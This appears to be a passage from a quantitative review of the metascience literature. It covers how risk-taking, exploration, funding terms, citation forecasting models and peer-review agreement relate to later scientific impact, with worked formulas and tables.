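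Riskier papers had more citations on average, as well as more variable ones. If scientists cared only about expected citations, a risky project would be worth choosing as long as

(chance of success) × (average citations if it succeeds)

was at least as high as for a repeat project. For a new project the break-even point is 8.38/11.00, or 76% of the repeat project's chance of success.

| Strategy | Average citations | Break-even chance, relative to repeat | Break-even chance if repeat projects succeed 80% of the time |
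|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8.38 | 100% | 80% |
| New | 11.00 | 76% | 61% |
| Jump | 12.90 | 65% | 52% |

Foster and colleagues think it unlikely that risky projects succeed this often, so the conservative strategy probably wins on average. Scientists seem to act accordingly, since about 86% of the links in the papers repeated known ones. That share hardly changed between 1983 and 2008, although the number of untested links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones.

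The calculation is different for someone who wants one great success more than a good average. The most-cited papers and papers by winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry contained more new links and new chemicals than typical papers did. *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks* (2024) found a similar pattern using a better comparison group, equally outstanding scientists who had not won. Prizewinners entered research areas that were new to them more often, and their work was already more innovative before the prize. But both studies select people who succeeded. Scientists whose risky research failed win no prizes, and some publish too little to be matched with a prizewinner.

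Useful failures earn few citations, so the break-even figures probably overstate how well risky work must do to be worthwhile for society.

### Exploring before focusing

Timing may matter as much as the amount of risk. Many scientists produce their most-cited papers in a cluster, or hot streak. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) looked at what 20,040 scientists did just before their hot streaks began. They grouped each scientist's papers into topics by shared references, then measured how evenly the papers were spread across those topics. A spread more even than the scientist's own average counts as exploration, and a narrower one counts as focus.

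A hot streak was 19.2% more likely to start when a period of exploration was followed by focus. This is a relative increase, so a chance of 10% would become about 12%. Exploration alone and focus alone each went with a lower chance than usual. The chemist John Fenn, for example, worked on many subjects before concentrating on electrospray ionisation, for which he shared the 2002 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Artists and film directors showed the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the finding is a quirk of scientific citations.

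Liu and colleagues call the effect modest and correlational. Success can cause focus, because a scientist who comes across something important will drop other topics to pursue it. The narrowing may therefore be a sign that the breakthrough has already happened. Advice to explore for two years and then focus would leave out the essential step of recognising which topic deserves the focus.

Scientists were less likely to settle on the most recent, most cited or most popular of the topics they had explored. A simple model using features like these, along with team size, predicted which topic a scientist would pick with an AUC of 0.83. However, the model predicts only the choice, and nobody can say whether another of the topics would have turned out better.

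### Funding that tolerates failure

Of these studies, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) has the strongest case for a causal interpretation. It compares two ways of funding biomedical research in the United States. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds specific projects for three to five years, asks for substantial preliminary evidence, and is unforgiving of failure at renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit, funds people. Its investigators get five years of funding, usually renewed at least once, and may change direction at any time. The first review is lenient, and those who lose their support get two more years of funding to wind down.

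HHMI picks outstanding scientists, so comparing them with average NIH grantees would be misleading. Azoulay and colleagues used NIH-funded scientists who worked in the same subfields and had won prestigious early-career prizes, and gave more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI investigators. They compared how each group's output changed over time. The sample included only 73 HHMI scientists, appointed from 1993 to 1995 and followed through 2006, according to *make better science less limits longer time* (2009), a post on the blog Guild of Scientific Troubadours.

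By Azoulay and colleagues' preferred estimates, HHMI support raised the number of papers by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%, so the share of papers in that top 1% rose by about 40%. HHMI investigators also published 35% more flops, papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. This is only weak evidence for Azoulay and colleagues' view that the scientists were taking more risks, because total output rose by about as much, leaving the share of flops roughly unchanged. The papers' keywords are better evidence of exploration, because they became more novel and changed more after the appointment.

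The design removes lasting differences between the groups, but HHMI did not choose its investigators at random. Its selectors may have spotted people who were about to do their best work anyway. HHMI investigators also had more money, more prestige and perhaps better students, and any of these could raise citations. Even if the programme did cause the gains, the study cannot separate the effect of tolerance of failure from the effects of freedom, longer terms or better feedback.

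Wu and colleagues also found a hint that the terms of ordinary grants matter. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged support from large government funders, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. This could be because funders choose projects cautiously or because scientists tend to stick to the plan they were funded for.

### What a chooser can know in advance

Someone deciding what to work on can observe only part of each condition.

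| Condition | Known before the work starts | Known only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Team size | How many people will take part | How many references and citations the paper gets |
| Unusual combination | Which fields the project will draw on | Whether the combination produces a result |
| Outsiders | The researchers' backgrounds and the target field | Whether that field publishes and uses the work |
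| Method or theory | The intended contribution | Whether others adopt it |
| Risky strategy | Whether anyone has tested the link before | Whether it yields anything publishable |
| Exploring, then focusing | Which topics the researcher has tried | Whether a hot streak has begun |
| Tolerant funding | The terms of the grant | How the same people would have done on other terms |

The features in the middle column are easy to check, and an AI system could collect them for thousands of proposals. Most are too weak or too uncertain as predictors to settle a choice between two particular projects. The most usable findings are about organising research so that people have time to try several topics before committing to one and aren't punished for early failures. A laboratory that runs AI agents could adopt both rules. It could also test them properly by assigning them to agents at random, which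 no funder in these studies did with scientists.

Azoulay and colleagues open their paper with the case of the geneticist Mario Capecchi, which shows why imitating the look of a breakthrough may not work. In 1980 Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but unanimously rejected the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought the DNA he introduced would almost never find its matching sequence among the cell's genes. Capecchi took the money and put nearly all his effort into the third project. Within four years he had strong evidence that it worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize.

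Capecchi's project succeeded because the DNA does sometimes pair with the matching sequence, and his boldness had no effect on that. Another scientist could choose an equally risky question, put nearly all the available effort into it against unanimous advice, and still fail. If one in fifty projects that reviewers dismiss this firmly works, then for each Capecchi, 49 scientists made the same gamble and lost their grants. To beat those odds, a scientist needs some reason to think the reviewers are wrong about these particular cells.

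## How far later impact can be predicted from the record

Someone choosing between two projects can also consult citation databases, which show how quickly past papers gathered citations and how many each scientist's papers have received so far. Models based on these records can forecast some things very accurately, such as a scientist's citation record five years from now. They are much worse at identifying individual breakthroughs, especially before the work is done.

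### Forecasting from early citations

Forecasting is easiest once a paper has been out for several years. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, modelled how a paper's citations build up from three factors. The first is preferential attachment, in which papers with many citations are more visible and so attract more. The second is ageing, in which a paper's novelty fades as later work absorbs its ideas. The third is fitness, the strength of the research community's response to a paper, which Wang and colleagues estimate from its citations.

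In the model, a paper's total citations at time t are

c(t) = m × (e^(λΦ(x)) − 1), where x = (ln t − μ)/σ.

Here λ is the paper's fitness relative to other papers, μ sets how soon the citations arrive, and σ sets how slowly they tail off. The constant m is the average length of a reference list, which Wang, Song and Barabási set at 30. Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x, so it climbs from 0 towards 1 as the paper ages. The lifetime total is m(e^λ − 1), which varies only with fitness. A paper with λ = 1 ends up with about 52 citations, compared with about 192 for λ = 2 and 573 for λ = 3. Because fitness is in the exponent, a small error in estimating it becomes a large error in the forecast.

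The model needs a paper's early citations to estimate the three values. Wang, Song and Barabási gave it the first five years of citations to physics papers from the 1960s and forecast a range for each paper's total 30 years after publication. For 93.5% of the papers, the true total fell inside the range. The range extends two standard deviations from the most likely total, so about 95% of totals should fall inside it if the uncertainty is estimated correctly. The result therefore suggests that the model estimated its uncertainty about correctly, but the ranges could still be very wide. Three older models did far worse, with more than half of the papers ending up above the range.

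Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*, repeated the analysis and found that the model produced implausible values for 14.75% of papers. These included fitness values above 10, which by the formula imply more than 660,000 lifetime citations. They also found that the model predicted long-term citations less well than the short-term count alone. In *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), the model's developers blamed overfitting, which happens when a flexible model fits the noise in a few data points. This can easily happen when a model has three adjustable values and only five years of citations to fit. They replied that a standard correction that penalises extreme values avoids the problem, and that their model beats the simple count even without it. Because the two teams disagree about this comparison, it makes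 sense to test such a model against early citation counts before using it.

Forecasts made before five years have passed are weaker. Stegehuis, Litvak and Waltman (2018), in *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications*, cite an analysis of all papers from 1980 in the Web of Science. The rank correlation between early citation counts and citations after 31 years was 0.27 in the first year and 0.76 in the third. If the relationship follows a bell curve, these correspond to pairwise accuracies of about 59% and 78%.

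Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2025) reached a similar estimate in *Enhancing the prediction of publications' long-term impact using early citations*, which followed 293,538 publications with at least one author in Italy. Impact after 11 years had a correlation of 0.39 with impact in the year of publication, and 0.72 with impact two years later. Adding details such as the journal, the authors and the number of readers on the reference manager Mendeley improved the predictions most in the first two years. They also report that their full model explains 76% of the variation from the publication year onwards, but that figure is probably inflated because their tables imply a regression without a constant term. Such a regression measures variation from zero instead of from the average, which makes the fit look better.

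Stegehuis and colleagues predicted a range of possible citation counts for each paper from how often other papers cite its journal and how many citations the paper gets in its first year. In 56,207 physics papers from 1984, both measures had less influence on the citations of top papers than on those of average ones. The forecasts can also become outdated. When the researchers fitted the model to papers from 1990 and applied it to papers from 2000, only 43% of the later papers fell below their predicted median, rather than the expected 50%, because reference lists had grown. Dividing every count by its average for the period corrected this.

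### Papers that wake late

Early citations are least informative about the papers that are eventually cited most. Wang, Song and Barabási found that early and long-term citations correlate for most papers, but not for these. They argue that the further a discovery departs from accepted ideas, the longer other scientists take to appreciate it. Their model also can't predict when developments elsewhere will revive interest in a paper. For example, citations to Erdős and Rényi's work on random graphs rose sharply four decades after publication, when network science emerged.

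A sleeping beauty is a paper that goes almost unnoticed for years and then suddenly attracts many citations. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) devised a score for this, the beauty coefficient. On a graph of a paper's citations per year, they draw a straight line from the year of publication to the peak year. For each year up to the peak, they subtract the actual citations from the height of the line and divide the difference by the actual citations, or by 1 if there were none. The score is the sum of these values.

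Suppose a paper gets no citations in its publication year or the next nine years, then 20 in year 10. The line rises by 2 a year, so the gaps are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, and the score is 90. A paper whose citations rise steadily from 0 to 20 over the same period scores 0.

Ke and colleagues scored 22 million papers and found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers. Most scores were low, but chance doesn't explain the high ones. When they shuffled the citations among physics papers, the highest score was 30, while one real physics paper scored 1,722. Many of the top sleeping beauties became influential more than 50 years after publication, and a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson took more than a century. The attention often came from other disciplines, so a forecaster watching only the paper's own field would have missed it.

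The evidence on whether novel papers also take longer to gain citations is mixed. In 2017, Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan reported that papers whose references combined journals for the first time were slow to gain citations but more likely to be highly cited in the long run. Li and colleagues, by contrast, describe atypical papers as attracting attention quickly. Both may be right, because the pairings in an atypical paper can be rare but not new.

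Li and colleagues also compared the most disruptive 5% of papers with the most atypical 5%. The disruptive papers had higher beauty coefficients in every discipline, period and team size. Some of this difference may come from the disruption index itself. Authors who cite a paper decades later have less reason to also cite its old references, so late citations tend to raise its disruption score.

Short citation windows therefore undervalue work that takes time to catch on, and a language model trained on such early counts would probably learn the same bias. The problem also affects journal rankings. The impact factor, a common measure of a journal's standing, counts citations in the first two years or so. The impact factor of the biology journal *Cell* fell from 38.7 in 1998 to around 30 a decade later. Over much the same period, more of the citations to its papers arrived after that window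 had closed, and Wang, Song and Barabási estimate that average lifetime citations rose from 366 for papers published in 1996 to 573 for those from 2005.

### The random-impact rule and the Q model

A project that hasn't started has no citations, so a forecaster has to rely on the scientist's earlier papers. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and measured each paper's impact by its citations after ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between, which they call the random-impact rule. For example, Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he did after Yale had forced him to retire.

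Most of the physicists published their top paper in the first 20 years of their careers. The timing looked the same when Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the impacts among each physicist's own papers, so the early peak reflects when scientists publish most of their papers and is not evidence that their ability declines. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports the same rule for careers outside science.

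The rule doesn't mean that all scientists have the same chance of a great paper. In Sinatra and colleagues' Q model,

impact = Q × p,

where p is the potential of a project and Q is a personal factor that stays the same throughout a career. Every scientist draws p at random from the same distribution. On a logarithmic scale the two terms add up, with a variance of 0.93 for p and 0.21 for Q. The personal factor therefore accounts for 0.21/(0.21 + 0.93), or 18%, of the variation in impact between papers.

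Consider two physicists with Q values of 1.6 and 4, one standard deviation below and above the typical value. The model's fitted curves give the following results:

| Project potential p | Share of projects at least this good | Citations if Q = 1.6 | Citations if Q = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 50% | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 8% | 16 | 40 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 80 | 200 |
| 125 | 0.0025% | 200 | 500 |

Only 5% of the physicists in the study ever wrote a paper with 200 or more citations. If the fitted curves hold at citation counts this high, the physicist with the higher Q writes one about once in 1,000 papers, and the other about once in 40,000. The difference in Q makes such a paper nearly forty times as likely, but almost every paper by either physicist gets fewer than 200 citations.

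For ordinary papers, the advantage is much smaller. If a forecaster knew only each physicist's exact Q, their forecasts would have a correlation of 0.43 with the logarithm of a paper's impact. Given two papers, they would pick the one with more impact about 64% of the time.

Nobody knows Q exactly. Sinatra and colleagues need about 20 papers to estimate it to within 10%, and each paper needs ten years of citations. Few people in a field as young as alignment research have such a record. The forecasts are also less certain than the model implies. When Sinatra and colleagues used physicists' first 20 papers to predict a later measure of their citation record, the actual value was within two standard deviations of the prediction for only 71% of them, compared with the roughly 95% expected.

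*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) argues that the Q model misses hot streaks because it describes differences between people, not changes within a career. Hot streaks are compatible with the random-impact rule, because if a streak can start at any point, the best paper can fall anywhere too. But someone who could tell that a streak had begun might predict the impact of the next few papers better than they could from Q alone.

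### Talent or accumulated luck

Sinatra and colleagues describe Q as a scientist's ability to make the most of available knowledge, but they concede that it could also reflect education, institution, gender or the size of a field. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) shows that similar patterns can arise even when all scientists are equally able.

Simkin simulated 1,000 scientists with 25 papers each. Most citations were copied from earlier papers' reference lists, and a citation was more likely to be copied if the cited scientist already had many citations. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If impact were spread at random over all papers, the chance of this would be 0.2%.

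Simkin and a colleague had earlier traced how misprints spread from one reference list to another, and estimated that scientists copy about 80% of citations. One article that never existed gathered 400 citations because a publisher had used it as an example in a template. But Simkin also reports that 27% of the winners of the Abel Prize, a leading award in mathematics, are among the most-cited 0.93% of mathematicians, which random citing can't explain.

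Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025), in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, put the objection on a firmer footing. They prove that a model in which all scientists start out identical can fit any set of careers exactly as well as the Q model does. In their alternative, the expected impact of each new paper depends on how the author's earlier papers did. With Sinatra and colleagues' variances, the expected logarithm of impact after n papers is

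(4.4 × overall average + sum of the scientist's own n results) / (4.4 + n).

The 4.4 is the ratio of the two variances, 0.93/0.21. The forecast for a newcomer is the overall average, and after four or five papers the scientist's own record makes up about half of the forecast.

The Q model leads to the same forecast, because someone unsure of a scientist's Q should weigh the record in exactly this way. The dispute therefore doesn't affect citation forecasts, but it matters a great deal for deciding whom to support. If early luck brings later success, a funder who backs scientists with high Q is partly rewarding past luck, and the same grant might have launched someone else's career. Gelastopoulos and colleagues cite a study of a European grant competition in which applicants who scored just above the funding line later won about twice as much funding as those just below it. The two groups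 had nearly equal scores, so the early win itself probably helped. Gelastopoulos and colleagues accept that real differences between scientists also play some part.

Stegehuis and colleagues left authors' past citations out of their forecasts for a related reason. If evaluators reward people for predicted success, and the prediction is based on past success, the forecast helps cause the success it predicts.

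### Why careers are easier to forecast than breakthroughs

Some published forecasts look far more accurate than this suggests. *Can Scientific Impact Be Predicted?* (Dong, Johnson and Chawla, 2016) used records of 1.7 million computer science authors to predict their h-index, the largest number h for which an author has h papers with at least h citations each. The model explained 92% of the variation in authors' h-indices five years ahead (an R² of 0.92) and 75% ten years ahead.

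Much of this accuracy arises because an h-index can never fall. In the same data, an author's current h-index correlates at 0.93 with the value five years later, so it alone explains 87% of the variation. If authors' current values had a standard deviation of 10 and their gains over the next five years were pure chance, with a standard deviation of 3, predicting the average gain for everyone would give an R² of 100/(100 + 9), or 0.92, without any insight into who will do good work. Penner and colleagues tested such forecasts on 762 physicists, cell biologists and mathematicians. According to The Scientist's *Impact Forecasts Cloudy*, the h-index did not predict impact well for early-career researchers, whose careers hiring committees most need to predict.

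Averaging also makes careers easier to forecast, because good and bad luck partly cancel out across papers while the personal factor is in all of them. In the Q model, Q explains 18% of the variation between single papers but 92% of the variation between scientists' averages over 50 papers (0.21/(0.21 + 0.93/50)). One can therefore forecast a career accurately while knowing very little about which paper will stand out.

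Dong and colleagues tried to predict whether a paper would have enough citations in five years to count towards its leading author's h-index. Their model had an F1 score of 0.99 for papers already published and 0.77 for new ones. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the successes and raises few false alarms. This doesn't test whether the model can predict breakthroughs, because a paper needs only eight citations to count if its leading author's future h-index is 8.

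The Q model attributes the other 82% of the variation between papers to luck, which here means everything that differs from one of a scientist's papers to the next. That includes which problem the scientist chose, how good the experiments were, and whether the idea was true. Sinatra and colleagues assumed that scientists draw their projects at random, and did not test whether anyone could have identified the good ones beforehand. Scientists who always choose well will have a high Q, but the model counts occasional good choices as luck. Someone who reads the proposal has information that a citation record doesn't contain, so they may be able to predict part of what the model counts as luck.

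## How well experts pick winners in advance

Grant reviewers score a plan before anyone has carried it out, and conference reviewers score a finished paper before most people have had a chance to cite it, so both sets of scores test research taste in advance. Grant review is closer to problem selection, because conference reviewers already know how the experiments turned out. A score can predict success only if it depends on the work and not just on who read it, so the first question is how much reviewers agree.

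### Agreement between conference committees

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at large conferences, and NeurIPS is one of the most prestigious. In 2014 its programme chairs had two separate committees review about a tenth of the submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that one committee accepted 43 of these papers and the other 44, but both accepted only 22 of the same papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same result from a larger repeat in 2021.

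| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two independent reviews | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Authors withdrew 118 papers after seeing the first reviews, and the 2021 figure counts these as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers. When the organisers asked the senior reviewers about the papers with conflicting decisions, 48% of the answers described a borderline paper with no real disagreement. But for 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

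Agreement was worst on the papers that the committees liked most. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would produce about one, so the committees agreed somewhat on which papers were outstanding. Still, each committee chose only about one in ten of the other's picks.

Nobody has repeated the experiment at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, but its reviews are public. Feilian Huang (2026) uses them in *The Review Lottery* to estimate that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend between 2017 and 2025. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because when Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, but the actual figure was 26.6%.

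Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a review score reflects the paper. They split each score into a part shared by all the paper's reviewers, the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. After they removed harshness, the other two parts contributed about equally to the variation in scores, so two reviewers' scores would correlate at about 0.5.

This probably overstates the agreement. Averages of several scores are more reliable than single scores. If two reviewers' scores correlate at r, the averages of two independent groups of n reviewers should correlate at

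R = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

With r = 0.5 and three reviewers in each group, R is 0.75. The two committees' averages in 2014 correlated at only 0.55, which corresponds to an r of about 0.29. The 2021 scores from before discussion, when most papers had four reviews, give an r of about 0.25. One likely reason for the difference is that reviewers on the same committee read one another's comments and converge. Feilian Huang notes that calculations of this kind count this convergence as information about the paper.

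A correlation near 0.3 would also match results from other fields. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) cites a combined analysis of 48 studies of journal reviewing, with an average of 0.34. For grant applications, *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) gives a typical range of 0.2 to 0.4.

### Agreement on grant applications

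Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) reconstructed the NIH's review process in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They had 43 reviewers assess the same group of 25 applications and found no agreement about their quality. An application's rating seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

Discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer together, but it did not make different panels agree. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), a set of slides from the same research programme, reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before the panels met. Afterwards, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them.

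Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, point out that all 25 applications in the experiment by Pier and colleagues had already won NIH funding, so there was little real difference in quality for reviewers to agree about. When Erosheva and colleagues used applications of every quality, from the NIH and another American review organisation, reliability was above 0.6. They show that reliability estimates of zero are likely when a study includes only the best applications, even if reviewers agree well across the full range. The Pier experiment therefore suggests only that reviewers can't rank strong applications consistently, not that review in general is arbitrary.

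*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund an application 81–82% of the time for the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the time for the top ones. Part of this gap comes from the cut-off. On a scale where 1 is best and anything below 2.0 is fundable, scores of 1.8 and 2.1 count as disagreement, even though they are closer together than 3.0 and 4.0, which count as agreement. Reviewers with more expertise did not agree more often than those with less.

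Choosing different reviewers would probably not help much either. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of applications to four Norwegian funders. Lasting differences between reviewers, such as a habit of scoring harshly, explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Adding reviewers would help, but at the reliabilities usually reported for a single grant reviewer, a funder would need 6 to 15 per application to reach a reliability of 0.75, which is commonly considered good.

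### Grant scores and later output

Even reviewers who agree could be wrong, so their scores also have to be compared with results. In the largest such comparison, Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) analysed more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, grants that scored one standard deviation worse received about 15% fewer citations on average, and led to 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer later patents.

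Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile score of 20 or better, where 0 is best, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the scores explained less than 1% of the variation in output (r² = 0.0078). They separated grants with above-median citations from the rest with an AUC of 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5. Seventeen percent of the grants with a perfect score produced no citations.

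Both results can be true, because Li and Agha's percentages describe averages over thousands of grants, while Fang and colleagues' r² describes how well the score predicts a single grant's output. In the narrower group, a score ten points better was still associated with about 96 more citations on average, and the median grant had 128. But output varied so much at every score that a ten-point difference does little to predict how any particular application will turn out.

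Fang and colleagues add that only scores of 2 or better stood out clearly, and that grants scored between 3 and 20 were practically indistinguishable. The second claim may be too strong, because they required each score to differ significantly from every worse one, including the next, and a gradual trend can easily fail that test.

Li and Agha found that the grant's year did not account for the relationship between scores and citations. The year was a possible explanation because citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while the NIH became more selective, so newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations.

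### Range restriction

Both NIH studies had outcomes only for funded applications. Leaving out the rejected ones narrows the range of reviewer scores, which weakens the measured correlation between scores and outcomes. This range restriction is the main objection to findings that reviewers predict badly.

Suppose reviewers' scores correlate at 0.3 with the later success of all applications, and that both follow a bell curve. A funder then backs the top fifth. The scores of the funded projects have only 47% of the original spread, but luck affects their results as much as before. The correlation among funded projects is

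r(funded) = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²),

where u is the spread of the funded projects' scores divided by the spread of all scores. With r = 0.3 and u = 0.47, the result is about 0.15.

| Share of applications funded | Spread of their scores (u) | Correlation among funded projects | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.30 | 9.0% |
| Half | 0.60 | 0.19 | 3.5% |
| A fifth | 0.47 | 0.15 | 2.1% |
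| A tenth | 0.41 | 0.13 | 1.6% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every row. They look worse in the lower rows only because the funder has already used most of what they know.

The same formula can be used in reverse to estimate the correlation across all applications. Fang and colleagues' r² corresponds to a correlation of 0.09 among roughly the top fifth. If the assumptions hold, the full correlation would be about 0.19, and the scores would explain 3–4% of the variation. The true figure could be higher, because a few very large citation counts weaken a correlation based on raw numbers. Range restriction is therefore a good objection to the claim that NIH scores are almost worthless, but correcting for it doesn't make them strong predictors.

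### What became of rejected papers

Conferences allow a better test, since rejected papers often appear somewhere else. Seven years after the 2014 experiment, Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations for all 414 accepted papers and for the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they could find. Review scores correlated with the logarithm of citations at 0.22 among rejected papers, but at only 0.05 among accepted papers, too small to distinguish from zero. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

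Range restriction would produce some of this difference even if reviewers were equally good at judging accepted and rejected papers. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers implies about 0.29 across all submissions and about 0.15 among the accepted ones. The observed correlation among accepted papers was 0.05, two standard errors below the implied value. Reviewers may in fact be worse at judging the best papers, but the evidence comes from one conference and, among rejected papers, covers only those that could be traced.

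Reviewers also answered a separate question about whether a paper might have a major impact. Their answers correlated with the accepted papers' citations at 0.16, more strongly than the overall score did. Their confidence in their own review had the strongest correlation, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which are also easier to use and cite. Another possibility is that reviewers feel confident about popular topics, where more people are available to cite a paper.

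Selective venues sometimes reject papers that go on to be highly cited. The most-cited paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 has more citations than all but two of those it accepted. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, of which 808 were eventually published somewhere. The journals had rejected the 14 most-cited of these, 12 without sending them to reviewers.

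The rejection of all 14 of the most cited papers is weaker evidence against the journals than it seems, because they turned down more than nine tenths of the 808 papers. If their decisions had been unrelated to citations, all 14 would still have been rejects about a third of the time. Across the whole sample, papers with lower review scores did receive fewer citations. The editors and reviewers had some skill on average but showed none in identifying the most cited papers, where it would have mattered most.

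### How evaluators treat novelty

One reason reviewers might miss exceptional work could be that they distrust new ideas. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues tested this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), using a real grant competition at a leading American research university. They randomly assigned proposals to evaluators, creating 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. They used medical keywords to measure how far each proposal was from the evaluator's work and how many of the proposal's keyword combinations were new to the literature.

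Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Evaluators and proposals were paired at random, so this can't be because experts received worse proposals. Experts may notice more flaws in work they know well. The finding means that a proposal's score will partly depend on how many specialists in its subject are on the panel.

Evaluators also gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. The experiment provides weaker evidence here because researchers cannot randomly assign novelty to proposals. Highly novel proposals may have been less feasible or less well developed, which would justify the lower scores. The study did not follow the projects to see how they turned out, so it does not show that the evaluators were wrong.

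### Review scores and disruption at ICLR

One study seems to show that reviewers can't recognise papers that change a field's direction. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Fan Huang, 2026) compared review scores with later disruptiveness for papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. The full dataset contains 36,113 submissions, including rejected ones.

The standard disruption index covered only 35% of these papers because most have too few citations between them to calculate it, so Huang relied mainly on a newer score, the embedding disruptiveness measure (EDM). To calculate EDM, a program follows citation links at random from paper to paper and uses these paths to place each paper at two points on a kind of map. One point represents the work the paper builds on, and the other the work that builds on it. The wider the angle between the two points, measured from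 the map's origin, the higher the score.

A paper's EDM had a correlation of −0.003 with its average review score and −0.005 with how much its reviewers differed. Accepted and rejected papers had nearly the same average EDM (0.760 and 0.762). Taken at face value, these figures mean that reviewers' opinions did not help predict which papers would redirect later research.

Selection effects make this result hard to interpret. The reported correlations cover 8,586 accepted papers, so range restriction applies to them. Comparing accepted papers with rejected ones avoids that problem, but a paper needs citation links to get an EDM score, and about 71% of the rejected submissions never reappeared in any index that Huang searched. The rejected papers in the comparison are therefore mostly those that reappeared.

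The score is also unstable. When Huang repeated the procedure with fewer random paths, generated in a different order, the new rankings had a slightly negative correlation with the original ones (−0.18 to −0.10). Runs that differed only in their random starting point correlated at about 0.55, and fewer than half of the papers in one run's top tenth were also in another's.

Noise like this can hide a real correlation. Suppose true disruptiveness correlates with review scores at 0.3. If repeated runs of a measure correlate at 0.55, the observed correlation would be about 0.3 × √0.55, or 0.22, which is easy to detect with thousands of papers. But it would be close to zero, however good the reviewers were, if repeated runs didn't correlate at all. Huang's tests show both levels of instability, so nobody can tell how much the near-zero result reflects the reviewers' judgment.

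EDM identifies the top 2% of papers by citations from other ICLR papers with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.60 for the standard index. But this only tests whether it can find papers that are popular within one conference. It also gives low scores to some work that clearly changed the field. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through SDEs*, a prize-winning 2021 paper on generating images with diffusion models, ranks at only the 26th percentile because later work stayed close to the work the paper built on.

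Huang also reports that reviewers undervalue certain kinds of papers. The largest gap is for papers that Huang grouped together because they had high EDM and weak or contested reviews, so the gap follows largely from how the group was defined. The study is a reason to look for a better measure of disruption, but only weak evidence that reviewers fail to recognize disruptive work.

### Authors who rank their own papers

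Authors know their work better than reviewers do, but they have a reason to exaggerate its quality. In a NeurIPS 2021 survey, Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the median author gave a submission about a 70% chance of acceptance, when the actual rate was about 26%. Asking authors to rank several of their own papers avoids this problem, because they can't rank them all first.

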